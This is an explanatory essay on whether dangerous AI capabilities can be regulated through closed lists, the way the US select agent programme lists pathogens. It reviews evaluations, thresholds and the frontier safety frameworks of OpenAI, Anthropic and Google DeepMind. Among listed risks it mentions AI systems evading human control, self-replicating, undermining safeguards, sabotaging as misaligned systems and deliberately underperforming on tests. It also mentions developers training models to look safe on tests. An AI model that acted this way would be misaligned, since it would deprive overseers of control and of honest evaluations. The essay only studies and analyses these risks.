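# Can dangerous AI capabilities be listed the way dangerous pathogens are?

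## How pathogen lists work and what they depend on

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that United States regulations name as potential severe threats to human, animal or plant health, and that only registered laboratories may hold, use or transfer. The anthrax bacterium, the smallpox virus and ricin are select agents. The regulations use a closed list, which covers only the items it names. Some people who study AI regulation have looked to this system as a model. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), for example, examines it for lessons for AI. General-purpose AI models can help with some tasks that governments would rather nobody performed, and a regulator who wants to control those abilities needs a way to specify them. Whether a list could specify them depends on why lists have worked for pathogens, to the extent that they have.

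In July 2026 the US government replaced its list-based policy for funding risky biology with an outcome-based rule, which covers any work that could produce a stated harmful result, whether or not it is on a list. The select agent list remained in law.

### The select agent list

In 1995 a microbiologist bought three vials of the plague bacterium after misrepresenting the reasons for the purchase, and was later convicted of mail and wire fraud. The case drew attention to how easily a person could legally obtain such organisms. In 1996 Congress responded with a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act that told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer between laboratories. HHS gave the work to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). After anthrax attacks killed five people in 2001, the USA PATRIOT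 Act of that year barred certain people from access to the listed agents, known as select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended federal control from transfer to possession and use, and made the Department of Agriculture responsible for agents that threaten animals and plants.

The two departments run the system together as the Federal Select Agent Program, which says its present regulatory form dates from 2003. According to the program's *About Us* page, it now regulates 63 agents and toxins. Its *Select Agents and Toxins List* includes 36 for the threat they pose to people, 13 for the threat to animals, 6 for the threat to plants, and 8 for the threat to both people and animals.

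Congress set the criteria for listing a human pathogen in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*. The Secretary of HHS must list each agent and toxin with "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". The Secretary must consider the effects of exposure on human health, how contagious the agent is, how it spreads to people, and whether effective drugs and vaccines exist. The Secretary may add other criteria, such as the needs of children, and must consult other agencies and outside scientists. The specific criteria all concern the organism or the medicine available against it. The law deals with who holds the agent and what that person intends separately, through the access rules.

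A 2010 executive order called for ranking the listed agents by risk. A 2012 amendment then created Tier 1 for agents that carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Tier 1 now has fifteen entries, including anthrax, Ebola, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, which is there because of the harm it could do to farming. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must meet additional requirements.

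A species name covers harmless strains as well as lethal ones, though, so the regulations make exceptions. They exclude low pathogenic strains of avian influenza and one of the two main branches of the monkeypox virus. They also exclude small amounts of toxin. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *HHS select agents and toxins*, an investigator may keep up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering, subject to some record-keeping.

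Anyone may also apply to have a weakened strain excluded. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* page lists the evidence needed: a documented history of the strain not causing disease, the specific mutations that weaken it, data on how often it reverts to its dangerous form, an account of how hard it would be to engineer the virulence back, and quantitative tests in animals or plants. Not every application succeeds. In 2024 the programme turned down a request for a weakened strain of African swine fever virus. When officials grant an exclusion, they publish it so that other laboratories can use the strain. The exclusion lapses for any laboratory that restores or enhances the strain's virulence. So, at least in marginal cases, whether a strain is regulated depends on what it can do as well as on whether the organism's name is on the list.

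The statute requires a review every two years, or more often if needed, but the list has changed slowly. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) added three viruses, including the SARS coronavirus, about nine years after the SARS epidemic of 2002–2003. The latest revision took effect on January 16, 2025, after formal proposals in 2020 and 2024. It removed five agents and raised Nipah virus to Tier 1, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's notice *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). The list had 67 entries in 2020, according to a copy of the program's website from that year. Since then it has gained one entry, a laboratory-made hybrid of the SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19, and lost five.

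### What listing triggers

A university that wants to start work on the plague bacterium needs a certificate of registration before it can acquire the bacterium. Its application names the agent, the people who will have access to it, the rooms, and the work, and inspectors visit to check these details. The university must typically renew the certificate every three years. The FBI also carries out a security risk assessment, an electronic records check, on each person who will have access. It looks for grounds for denying access that Congress has written into law, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful presence in the country, or unlawful drug use.

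At the end of 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, 230 organisations held registrations, a little over half of them for Tier 1 agents, and 8,902 people had permission to work with select agents. The programme granted 4,210 access approvals that year, and the FBI identified 18 people who were legally barred from access. Inspectors made 196 visits, some of them unannounced. (For 2025 the programme lists 164 final inspection reports.) The programme must approve each transfer of a select agent in advance, and it approved 231 in 2024. Every laboratory, registered or not, must immediately report a theft, loss or release. Civil penalties for violations can reach $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, and the programme can also suspend or revoke a registration or refer a case to the FBI.

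A few kinds of experiment need their own permission on top of all this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricted experiments* section forbids a laboratory to perform them, or even to keep their products, without approval from the Secretary. The 2024 report describes three:

- giving a select agent resistance to a drug when it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control;
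- making DNA that contains the genes for an extremely lethal toxin (only botulinum neurotoxin currently meets the numerical cut-off, a lethal dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight);
- creating hybrids of the two SARS viruses.

The programme received two such requests in 2024, both to produce versions of botulinum neurotoxin, and approved both.

The rules place a considerable burden on institutions. When CDC posted its draft of the present rules, *Sweeping controls on select agents* (Brickley) reported an estimated first-year cost of $23,400 to $730,400 per affected institution.

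### Dual-use research of concern

The select agent rules govern who may hold a microbe and have much less to do with what a scientist learns from it. That gap became a public controversy in late 2011, after two research groups, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 avian influenza so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the standard animal model for human influenza. H5N1 kills a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it has spread poorly from person to person. The virus was a select agent, but making it more transmissible is not one of the three restricted experiments.

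Biosecurity officials call this sort of work dual-use research of concern (DURC): life-science research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm. In March 2012 the government issued a policy that made federal agencies look for DURC in the research they funded. A companion policy of September 2014 placed duties on the universities and institutes themselves. Both policies combined two closed lists. One held 15 agents and toxins, all of them select agents. It resembled Tier 1 without matching it: highly pathogenic avian influenza and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus were among the 15, and neither is in Tier 1 today. The other list held seven types of experiment, which the policies defined by their expected effect:

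- making the agent more harmful;
- defeating immunity or vaccination;
- conferring resistance to treatment, or helping the agent escape detection;
- making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible;
- re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The policies required a DURC assessment only for projects that matched an item on each list. The 2014 procedure for a proposal to make highly pathogenic avian influenza spread between mammals was as follows.

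1. The lead scientist checked the agent. Highly pathogenic avian influenza was one of the 15, so the project went to the institution's review committee. A low pathogenic strain was not on the list, and a project that used one could have stopped here.
2. The committee checked the experiment type. The whole aim of the project was to raise transmissibility, and adapting a bird virus to mammals would probably count as changing its host range too.
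3. The committee then decided whether the work met the definition of DURC. It had to ask, for instance, whether publishing the mutations would let another laboratory build the same virus. The institution had 30 days after its review to notify the agency that paid for the research.
4. If the answer was yes, the committee weighed the risks against the benefits. Knowing the mutations might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in wild birds or poultry. The institution then had 90 days to draft a plan for reducing the risk, which could change the design of the experiment, add safety and security measures, or settle how the scientists would communicate their results.
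5. The funding agency reviewed the plan and worked with the institution to settle a final version, and the committee looked at it again at least once a year. Where no plan could bring the risk down far enough, the 2012 policy allowed the agency to ask for voluntary redactions, to seek classification of the work, or to withdraw the money.

The two lists, one of fifteen agents and one of seven effects, make 105 combinations, and a scientist could check a project against them in an afternoon. Every decision after that check required judgement, and experts disagreed sharply about the H5N1 work. A national advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out key details and then, about three months later, supported publication of revised papers.

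The DURC policies were also weaker than the select agent rules. Anderson-Samways and Acharya point out that the policies applied only to institutions that received federal funding, whereas the select agent rules bind everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties beyond the select agent programme. A registered company with no federal funding could have done the ferret experiment without a DURC review. The government has since replaced both policies, first in 2024 and again in 2026.

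### The record

Evidence on whether the select agent list has made anyone safer is suggestive but thin. Anderson-Samways and Acharya collected what they could find, including interviews with three former CDC officials. In 2016 the programme had about 300 registered organisations, and by then it had suspended or revoked about 10 registrations. By late 2021 it had also prevented about 10 restricted experiments. They conclude that the programme seems to have had a positive effect, since risky behaviour evidently occurs and somebody now stops it.

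That seems right but incomplete. About 10 sanctions in more than a decade, among a few hundred laboratories, show that inspectors sometimes find conditions bad enough to shut work down. It is much harder to estimate how many thefts or infections would have followed if they had not, because nobody has a comparison group of similar laboratories without inspectors. These counts also may not include the most important effect of a licensing system, because a laboratory that would fail an inspection has a reason never to apply. The former officials recalled that some applicants never got through the initial process.

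The programme makes stronger claims for itself, reporting no confirmed theft from a registered laboratory since 2003, no deaths among laboratory workers, and no illness in the general public from work with these agents in regulated laboratories. This is weak evidence on its own, because the programme is describing its own performance and such events would be rare under almost any system. The figures on accidents are more informative. Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, ranging from needlesticks to spills, and none led to illness. Registered laboratories reported 83 of them. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, which typically test samples from patients and discover only afterwards what they have been handling. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment after a release, 876 worked in unregistered laboratories. This pattern is consistent with registration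 improving safety, but a laboratory that knows it is working with anthrax would take more care than one that does not, even without a federal programme.

Overall, the evidence supports the modest claim that the list gives the government working control over access to dangerous agents it already knows about. Anderson-Samways and Acharya are much less positive about how well it works for agents that nobody has made yet.

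### Five conditions for a closed list

No statute sets out the conditions a hazard must meet for this kind of control to work, but five can be inferred from how the programme operates: the hazard is a distinct thing, it is known before it does harm, it is possible to test whether something is on the list, the list changes slowly, and most useful work does not involve anything on the list. Each condition is a matter of degree, and pathogens meet some of them imperfectly.

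*The hazard is a distinct thing.* A laboratory can count its vials of plague bacteria, lock them up, ship them or destroy them. Nearly everything in the programme depends on this. A laboratory that wants to leave must prove that it has destroyed its stocks or transferred them to another registered holder. Of the nine losses reported in 2024, the laboratory recovered the material in one case and the other eight were attributed to record-keeping, a conclusion that makes sense only for something that can be inventoried. Genetics has made the hazard somewhat less distinct. The regulations also cover nucleic acids that can produce infectious forms of a listed virus, and the National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) recorded the concern that natural variation and deliberate modification make it unclear what any list of species names covers.

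*It is known before it does harm.* A regulator can list only what somebody has already identified. Pathogens have usually been identified through natural outbreaks, and the SARS virus was listed after it had caused an epidemic. Listing it could still prevent later harm from a theft or a laboratory escape. This works because officials learn of the threat from a natural outbreak before any misuse in a laboratory, and because the stored virus is the same one that caused the outbreak. They would get no such warning of a pathogen that first existed in the laboratory of someone who meant to use it.

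*Membership can be tested.* Laboratories can usually tell whether a sample contains a select agent, and routinely do. In 2024 the programme received 1,484 reports of agents that laboratories had identified during diagnosis and similar work. When only some strains of a species are listed, regulators have tried to set a numerical threshold. Newcastle disease virus, which infects poultry, counts as virulent if it scores 0.7 or more on an index of how badly it harms day-old chicks, or if one of its proteins has a particular sequence. Officials acknowledge in a note on the list that failing to find that sequence does not rule out a virulent virus. Laboratories can also run the test in containment without releasing the agent.

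*The list changes slowly.* The last revision took more than four years from first proposal to final rule, but the delay did not leave the list badly out of date, because pathogens such as the anthrax bacterium were essentially the same in 2025 as in 2020. A stable list lets inspectors learn the hazards and laboratories build the right rooms. If important new agents appeared every few months, a two-year review would always be behind, however well the staff did their jobs.

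*Most useful work lies outside the list.* Controls as expensive as the ones Brickley described are workable because they apply to only 230 organisations, a small part of American biology. Had the list included *E. coli*, which molecular biologists use every day, the same rules would have halted much of the field. Congress plainly had this problem in mind, since the statute also requires that agents remain appropriately available for research and education. Officials also revise the list. Three of the five agents they removed in January 2025 were species of *Brucella*, which had been the agents most frequently registered with CDC. Exclusions for weakened strains also keep useful work outside the rules. They let vaccine researchers use an organism's useful properties without its dangerous ones, which is possible only if the two can be separated.

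### General-purpose models, capabilities and evaluations

A general-purpose model, such as those behind popular chatbots, is an AI model trained on broad data that can do many kinds of task, including tasks its developer did not plan for. It is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters, often many billions of them. At the start of training, the parameters are more or less random and the output is gibberish.

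In the first and usually largest stage of training, called pretraining, a computer has the network predict the next fragment of a passage from an enormous collection of text, then compares the prediction with the actual fragment. An algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The computer repeats this over trillions of fragments, and no one programs in rules of grammar or facts about chemistry. A network that predicts the next line of a virology paper well must have learned something about virology, and it learns this through the same process, and stores it in the same parameters, as everything else.

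In further training, people or automated graders score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model learns to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and it gets better at problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. Developers then often connect the model to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps.

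AI researchers use "capability" to mean a kind of task that a model can perform when it is suitably prompted, given tools or further trained. A model that refuses to explain a laboratory technique may still have the capability, and a rephrased request or extra training may bring it out. Researchers call drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation". A failed test is hard to interpret because the model may lack the capability, or the testers may not have found how to elicit it.

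The test is an evaluation, a defined set of tasks and a scoring method that developers or outside testers use to measure a capability. One type is an examination. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from a Washington research institute, describes a 2025 test of the ability to troubleshoot complex virology protocols, on which OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. Another type measures uplift, the improvement in a person's ability to do something harmful that comes from using a model. Testers usually give a group of people a task, let some of them use the model, and compare their scores with those of the rest. Both types are normally done on paper or on a screen, so a high score does not show how well a person using the model would perform at a laboratory bench.

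A capability threshold is a stated level of a capability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. CSIS gives an early example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A trial tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people plan and acquire a biological weapon. The model would count as substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse if participants using it scored 80 per cent. One participant, an Anthropic employee, scored 91 per cent with the model's help, but the average across participants was below 80. Whether the model had crossed the threshold therefore depended on whether the company counted that participant's score or the average. A microbiologist identifying a sample of plague doesn't have to make such a choice. Anthropic activated its next level of safeguards a few months later, for the more capable Claude Opus 4.

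## The argument that AI hazards cannot be listed

Anthropic's trial at least tested for a danger that people had already thought of. A more basic objection to listing AI hazards is that regulators often won't know what to test for, and that whatever they find will be hard to separate from ordinary usefulness. Different writers have supplied different parts of this argument, which runs roughly as follows:

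1. General-purpose models acquire capabilities that nobody predicted, and some of these go unnoticed until after release.
2. Dangerous capabilities draw on the same knowledge and skills as useful ones.
3. Whether a capability does harm depends on who uses it, with what tools and in what setting, and a model usually has no access to that information.
4. So no list of dangerous capabilities can do for AI what the select agent list does for pathogens.

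Defenders of the premises disagree about policy. Some who stress unforeseen capabilities want governments to regulate the most advanced models directly, while those who stress context think developers and regulators already focus too much on the model itself.

### Unforeseen capabilities

Developers can forecast a new model's average error in predicting text very well, because it falls along a smooth curve as they add computing power, data and parameters. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argue that performance on specific tasks can still be very hard to predict. Any single task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can jump while the average error barely moves. They compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a whole season. One of their examples is three-digit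 addition, which only the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 got right most of the time.

Ganguli and colleagues also argue that even a finished model can have whole areas of competence that nobody knows about until someone asks the right question, so a regulator who waits to test it could still miss some. They demonstrated this by having language models predict whether defendants would reoffend, a task the models were never intended for. They gave the models short descriptions of defendants, based on records from a Florida county. The largest model was right 63 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for COMPAS, an algorithm built for the purpose. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants at 2.2 times the rate for white defendants, a worse ratio than COMPAS's. The predictions were poor, and many people think no machine should make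 them, but the ability had appeared without anyone trying to create it and probably wouldn't have been on an official list of things to look for.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) call this the "unexpected capabilities problem" in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and add that a model can gain capabilities after its release. Customers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Users find better ways to prompt it, such as asking it to reason step by step, which was one of the most effective early discoveries. Programmers connect it to new tools, and the paper compares the model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on her tools. As a result, the tests a model passed before release no longer describe what people can do with it, even if the model itself has not changed.

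If capabilities do arrive in this way, officials can't count on knowing about a hazard before it does harm, they can't treat a negative test as final, and a list that takes years to revise would usually be out of date. That puts three of the five conditions in doubt. Researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are, but the argument would hold even without sudden jumps, because there are too many possible tasks to test them all and people keep improving models after release.

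### Shared skills

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that even a regulator who knew which capabilities to fear would struggle to restrict them without restricting much else. They think that a would-be bioterrorist can already learn online how to create a pathogen. The hard parts are getting the materials, growing cells without killing them or becoming infected, and spreading the result. Most of the questions such a person would ask a model are about synthetic biology in general, so ensuring that the model never helped would mean having it refuse all bioengineering questions.

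This argument was written before the 2025 test in which o3 beat most expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The result makes its description of the problem look more accurate, since a student with a failed experiment needs the same troubleshooting help as a terrorist. It also makes the problem more worrying, because it suggests that models can help with some of the hard parts, at least on paper.

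Anderljung and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the two uses are even closer. An AI assistant helps create new vaccines but, without safeguards, can also predict the genetic make-up of pathogens that would escape a vaccine. A scientist who wants a vaccine to keep working has good reason to ask how the pathogen might escape it. The old DURC policies also included defeating vaccination among their seven types of experiment. Software has a similar problem, because the skills programmers use to find and fix bugs are also useful for finding weaknesses to attack. Anderljung and colleagues note that nearly all attempts to stop bad uses of AI also hinder good ones.

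A list of hazards is practical only if most useful work lies outside it, and that condition may not hold for AI. Listing "advanced biology" as a dangerous capability would be like making *E. coli* a select agent. Biologists can often avoid the problem by using a weakened strain, but it would take experiments to find out whether developers can do anything similar to a model.

### Combinations of skills

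A regulator who can't list broad fields would also have trouble listing narrower skills, because people combine skills, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of skills.

A model with 20 skills, each harmless on its own, has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of skills and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples, any of which might be dangerous. If the model gains one more skill, the regulator has 20 new pairs and 190 new triples to consider. By contrast, the two DURC lists produced 105 combinations.

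Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attack that combines several capabilities. An AI system scans social media profiles for information about a target, writes a phishing email (one that tricks the recipient into giving access), takes over the account, extracts information and hides its tracks. Two of these steps, reading public profiles and writing persuasive emails, are ordinary office skills. A list of dangerous capabilities that included them would cover a large part of white-collar work, but leaving them out would miss part of the attack.

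There are 1,140 triples to check, but nearly all of them are presumably harmless. A regulator can also list harmful tasks instead of skills. The single entry "carries out a cyberattack from start to finish" covers every combination of skills that achieves it. Somebody still has to think of the task, though, and testers still have to find the combination that achieves it. So the number of combinations is a strong objection to listing skills but a weaker one to listing harmful tasks.

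### Harm that depends on the setting

Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The page behind the link makes the email malicious, and the model has no access to that page, so it could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

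They make a similar point about disinformation. Even if a model never stated a falsehood, a propagandist could use it to summarise true news stories and then add misleading context. They cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did.

They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of blocked websites stop phishing emails whether a person or an AI wrote them. Companies can also watch for suspicious accounts, which is easier than judging a single request because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests together and sometimes at the attack that followed.

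On this view, a dangerous capability isn't a distinct thing the way a vial of plague bacteria is, and testing the model alone can't show whether it is dangerous. The contrast is only partial, because the harm a vial can do also depends on who has it, which is why the select agent rules vet people too. But plague bacteria can infect even a careful scientist with good intentions, so there is reason to control them whoever holds them, and that reason doesn't apply to a well-written email.

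Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mostly about misuse, and they think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and some other failures. They say little, for example, about models that evade human control, where there may be no malicious user. They also accept that some outputs are harmful in any setting, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In a short reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that ruling out either in advance doesn't help.

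### The comparison with select agents

Anderson-Samways and Acharya compare AI directly with the select agent programme and reach a more moderate conclusion. They think lists work well when officials know both that a hazard is severe and how to control it. A list then gives laboratories clear instructions, requires less expertise from inspectors, and lets them ignore the many organisms that pose little danger. Lists work badly when a risk is extreme, uncertain and changing quickly. Broad categories fail to single out the worst cases, experts disagree about what meets the criteria, and entries go out of date.

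Their main biological example is a pathogen engineered to be more dangerous. Even well-informed experts may disagree about whether a particular experiment would produce one, so a yes-or-no list handles the question poorly. They expect the same problem with AI. They conclude that AI rules should almost certainly include a strong risk-based part, in which regulators assess each case on its own facts, alongside a list of known hazards.

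They offer Canada as a model. The Canadian government licenses work with human pathogens generally, and it requires research laboratories to plan for the risks of dual-use work, including work on newly engineered organisms. It also applies stricter rules to a list of especially dangerous agents, which account for only 0.2 per cent of the laboratory work it regulates.

The uncertainty that makes a list inadequate may also weaken the main alternative, risk assessment. In 2010 a National Academies committee considered whether officials could regulate organisms by dangerous traits predicted from their genes, rather than by name. It concluded that sufficiently reliable predictions were decades away, and perhaps more than a century away. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think that predicting what an AI model will be able to do may be similarly hard. They suggest several ways to compensate, including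 slowing or pausing development when there is too little evidence, and using several independent safeguards so that safety does not depend on any one of them.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya also worry that organizations could game inspections and tests. Laboratories can tidy up before an inspection, and a study of about 2,250 violations of the select agent rules found that unannounced inspections uncovered more of the high-risk ones. AI developers could go further and train a model to look safe on a published test. They therefore recommend keeping the tests private and changing them often.

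Their study is better evidence about biology than about AI. They acknowledge that some of their lessons for AI don't rest on the programme's record, and they rely on earlier AI research for the claim that capabilities emerge unexpectedly, without adding independent support. They also use "checklist" for both the list of agents and the safety measures that inspectors check. The list fails to cover newly engineered pathogens, while gaming is mainly a problem with the safety measures, so a regulator could fix either problem without fixing the other.

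### Complete lists and useful lists

The argument succeeds fairly easily against a complete list, because a single important capability that nobody foresaw would make the list incomplete. But a list that misses many dangerous capabilities can still be useful if it prevents enough harm to justify the burdens it imposes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the listed capabilities account for 40 per cent of the harm that AI models would otherwise do, and that the safeguards listing triggers prevent half of it. The list would miss most of the danger but still prevent a fifth of the harm. To rule out every list, an opponent would have to show that the listed share will always be tiny, that the safeguards will hardly work, or that listing will always do more harm than good.

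A list would cover only a tiny share of the harm from AI only if nearly all of that harm came from capabilities that people can't yet name. Anderljung and colleagues name four dangerous capabilities, which they call "just a few salient possibilities": helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control. They also discuss letting an expert regulator keep and revise a list. They worry that the list could be too rigid for the pace of AI progress, that regulators might keep expanding it until it overburdened developers, and that it wouldn't settle in advance which training projects the law covers. These are real drawbacks, but they don't show that every list would fail.

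The effect of listing on useful work depends on what listing requires. If developers had to remove every listed capability, they would also lose useful ones that rely on the same skills. If listing meant tighter security, checks on customers or closer monitoring, much of the useful work could continue at some extra expense, as research on plague does in registered laboratories.

The argument that AI hazards cannot be listed works only if harm depends so much on context that safeguards tied to a capability almost never help. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that. They want testers to give early warning when models can automate a complex cyberattack, so that others can prepare defences. Those testers need at least a rough list of what to look for.

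Partial lists can also help while a definition remains unsettled. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues commented on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST for models that could pose serious security risks. They recommended leaving the definition somewhat vague, because nobody is sure which models could pose such risks. But they also wanted NIST to give examples of models that probably qualify, such as any trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models that probably don't, such as those that handle only images. Many developers would then know whether the guidance covered their models, though those near the boundary would remain uncertain.

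A stronger argument against all lists might be that a partial list is worse than none. Developers might concentrate on passing the listed tests, and officials might treat any model that passed as safe. If most of the danger lay outside the list, that false confidence could do more harm than the list prevented. Anderson-Samways and Acharya take the gaming problem seriously, but they respond by keeping the list and adding risk-based rules.

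## The argument that a short list of dangerous capabilities works

People who favour listing AI hazards mostly accept that the list will miss some. In 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which named nine capabilities for developers to test: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself outside its developer's control). They warned that testers could not anticipate every route to disaster, but still recommended the tests, along with separate tests of whether a model was inclined to use such capabilities to do harm.

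Several of the nine capabilities can contribute to harm but are not necessarily harmful in themselves. Long-horizon planning, for example, is useful for terrorism but also for ordinary work such as catering a wedding. The three companies' current lists are shorter, and their main entries mostly describe terrible harms that a model could help cause.

### Why a few entries might be enough

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assumes that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could create new risks of severe harm. OpenAI's high threshold for severe harm makes this more plausible. The harm must involve thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most of what people dislike about AI falls well short of that. A court that relied on the language models' unforeseen ability to predict reoffending could have done real injustice, but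 the harm would not have come near OpenAI's threshold. An unforeseen capability makes this kind of list incomplete only if it creates a new risk of harm on that scale or greatly increases an existing one.

There are probably not many ways to kill thousands of people. A person who wants to do so needs something like a disease, a poison or control of critical machinery. A developer can therefore start with the catastrophe and work backwards to the capabilities it requires. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. Such entries name harmful tasks, so they avoid most of the problem with combinations of skills.

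That method depends heavily on what counts as "foreseeable", though. The claim that a few capabilities account for most of the feared catastrophic harm is an expert judgement, since there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the shares. Agreement among the companies, for instance on biological weapons, is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently, because they read each other's documents. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its criteria and that some of its procedures parallel Anthropic's.

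The case for listing would survive a much smaller share, since a partial list can still prevent enough harm to be worth having.

### What the developers list

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that version tied capability levels to required safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and this report uses version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI announced a revision of its framework in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but gave no new list of categories. The table shows the main entries in each framework, using the April 2025 version of OpenAI's.

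| Framework | Misuse by people | Automation of research | Models acting outside human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks. Under study: nuclear and radiological weapons | AI self-improvement | Under study: long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, deliberately doing badly on tests |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones | Automated research in fields that affect international security, with tests for now only in AI | Sabotage by misaligned systems in high-stakes settings |
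| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Substantially faster AI progress; full automation of AI research teams | Stealth and situational awareness, at a lower "tracked" level |

A misaligned system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind's "tracked" level, new in April 2026, is for risks the company considers significant but less than severe.

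All three companies list biological weapons and the automation of AI research. The second has no close equivalent among pathogens. A model that speeds up AI research harms nobody directly, but it could bring about the other dangers faster than people can prepare for them.

OpenAI has three main categories with two thresholds each, "High" and "Critical", for a total of six entries, compared with 63 on the select agent list. But its list is short partly because each entry is broad. The single category of biological and chemical capabilities covers help with every pathogen on the select agent list and many that are not on it. The "Critical" threshold also refers to the federal government's lists, since a model can meet it by helping an expert develop something comparable to a new "CDC Class A" agent, meaning one that kills many of its victims and spreads easily.

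Because the entries are this broad, what the list covers depends mostly on their definitions, which differ between companies. OpenAI's lower biological threshold covers help to a novice beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world that has no generative AI, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline. Two companies could therefore test the same model, get the same scores, and disagree about how much it had added.

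The entries on AI research show the same problem with numbers. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months. One way to reach Anthropic's threshold is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies them by 9 × 9 = 81. If automation tripled the rate of progress, that would be enough for Anthropic's test of speed but well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. Google DeepMind's corresponding entry requires progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no figure.

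These lists at least change quickly. Google DeepMind has published four versions since May 2024, according to its *Frontier Safety* page, and Anthropic had published nine by July 2026, five of them that year. The objection that a list cannot keep up with AI is therefore weaker against a list that its owner can rewrite in a few months than against one that needs a formal rule to change, such as the select agent list. However, the owner can also remove entries just as quickly.

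### How OpenAI decides what belongs on the list

OpenAI promotes a capability to its main list, the "Tracked Categories", only if the risk meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: it is possible to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: there is a plausible account of how someone, or the model itself, would cause severe harm.
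- *Net new*: people could not bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those perpetrators using the tools of about 2021, without frontier AI.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: the harm is felt at once, or nothing feasible could prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Congress's criteria for human pathogens overlap with these in two ways. Both include the severity of the harm, and the criterion of whether anything could remedy it resembles the statute's criterion about drugs and vaccines. The two sets differ because the lists have different purposes.

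"Net new" would be a strange criterion for pathogens. Anthrax and plague have killed people for centuries, and the law regulates them for how dangerous they are, whether or not the danger is recent. The criterion makes sense for OpenAI, which is deciding what its own product adds to a world that already has textbooks and search engines. But it means that OpenAI's list measures a change in risk rather than a hazard, as the select agent list does.

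I find the measurability criterion harder to defend as a condition for the main list.

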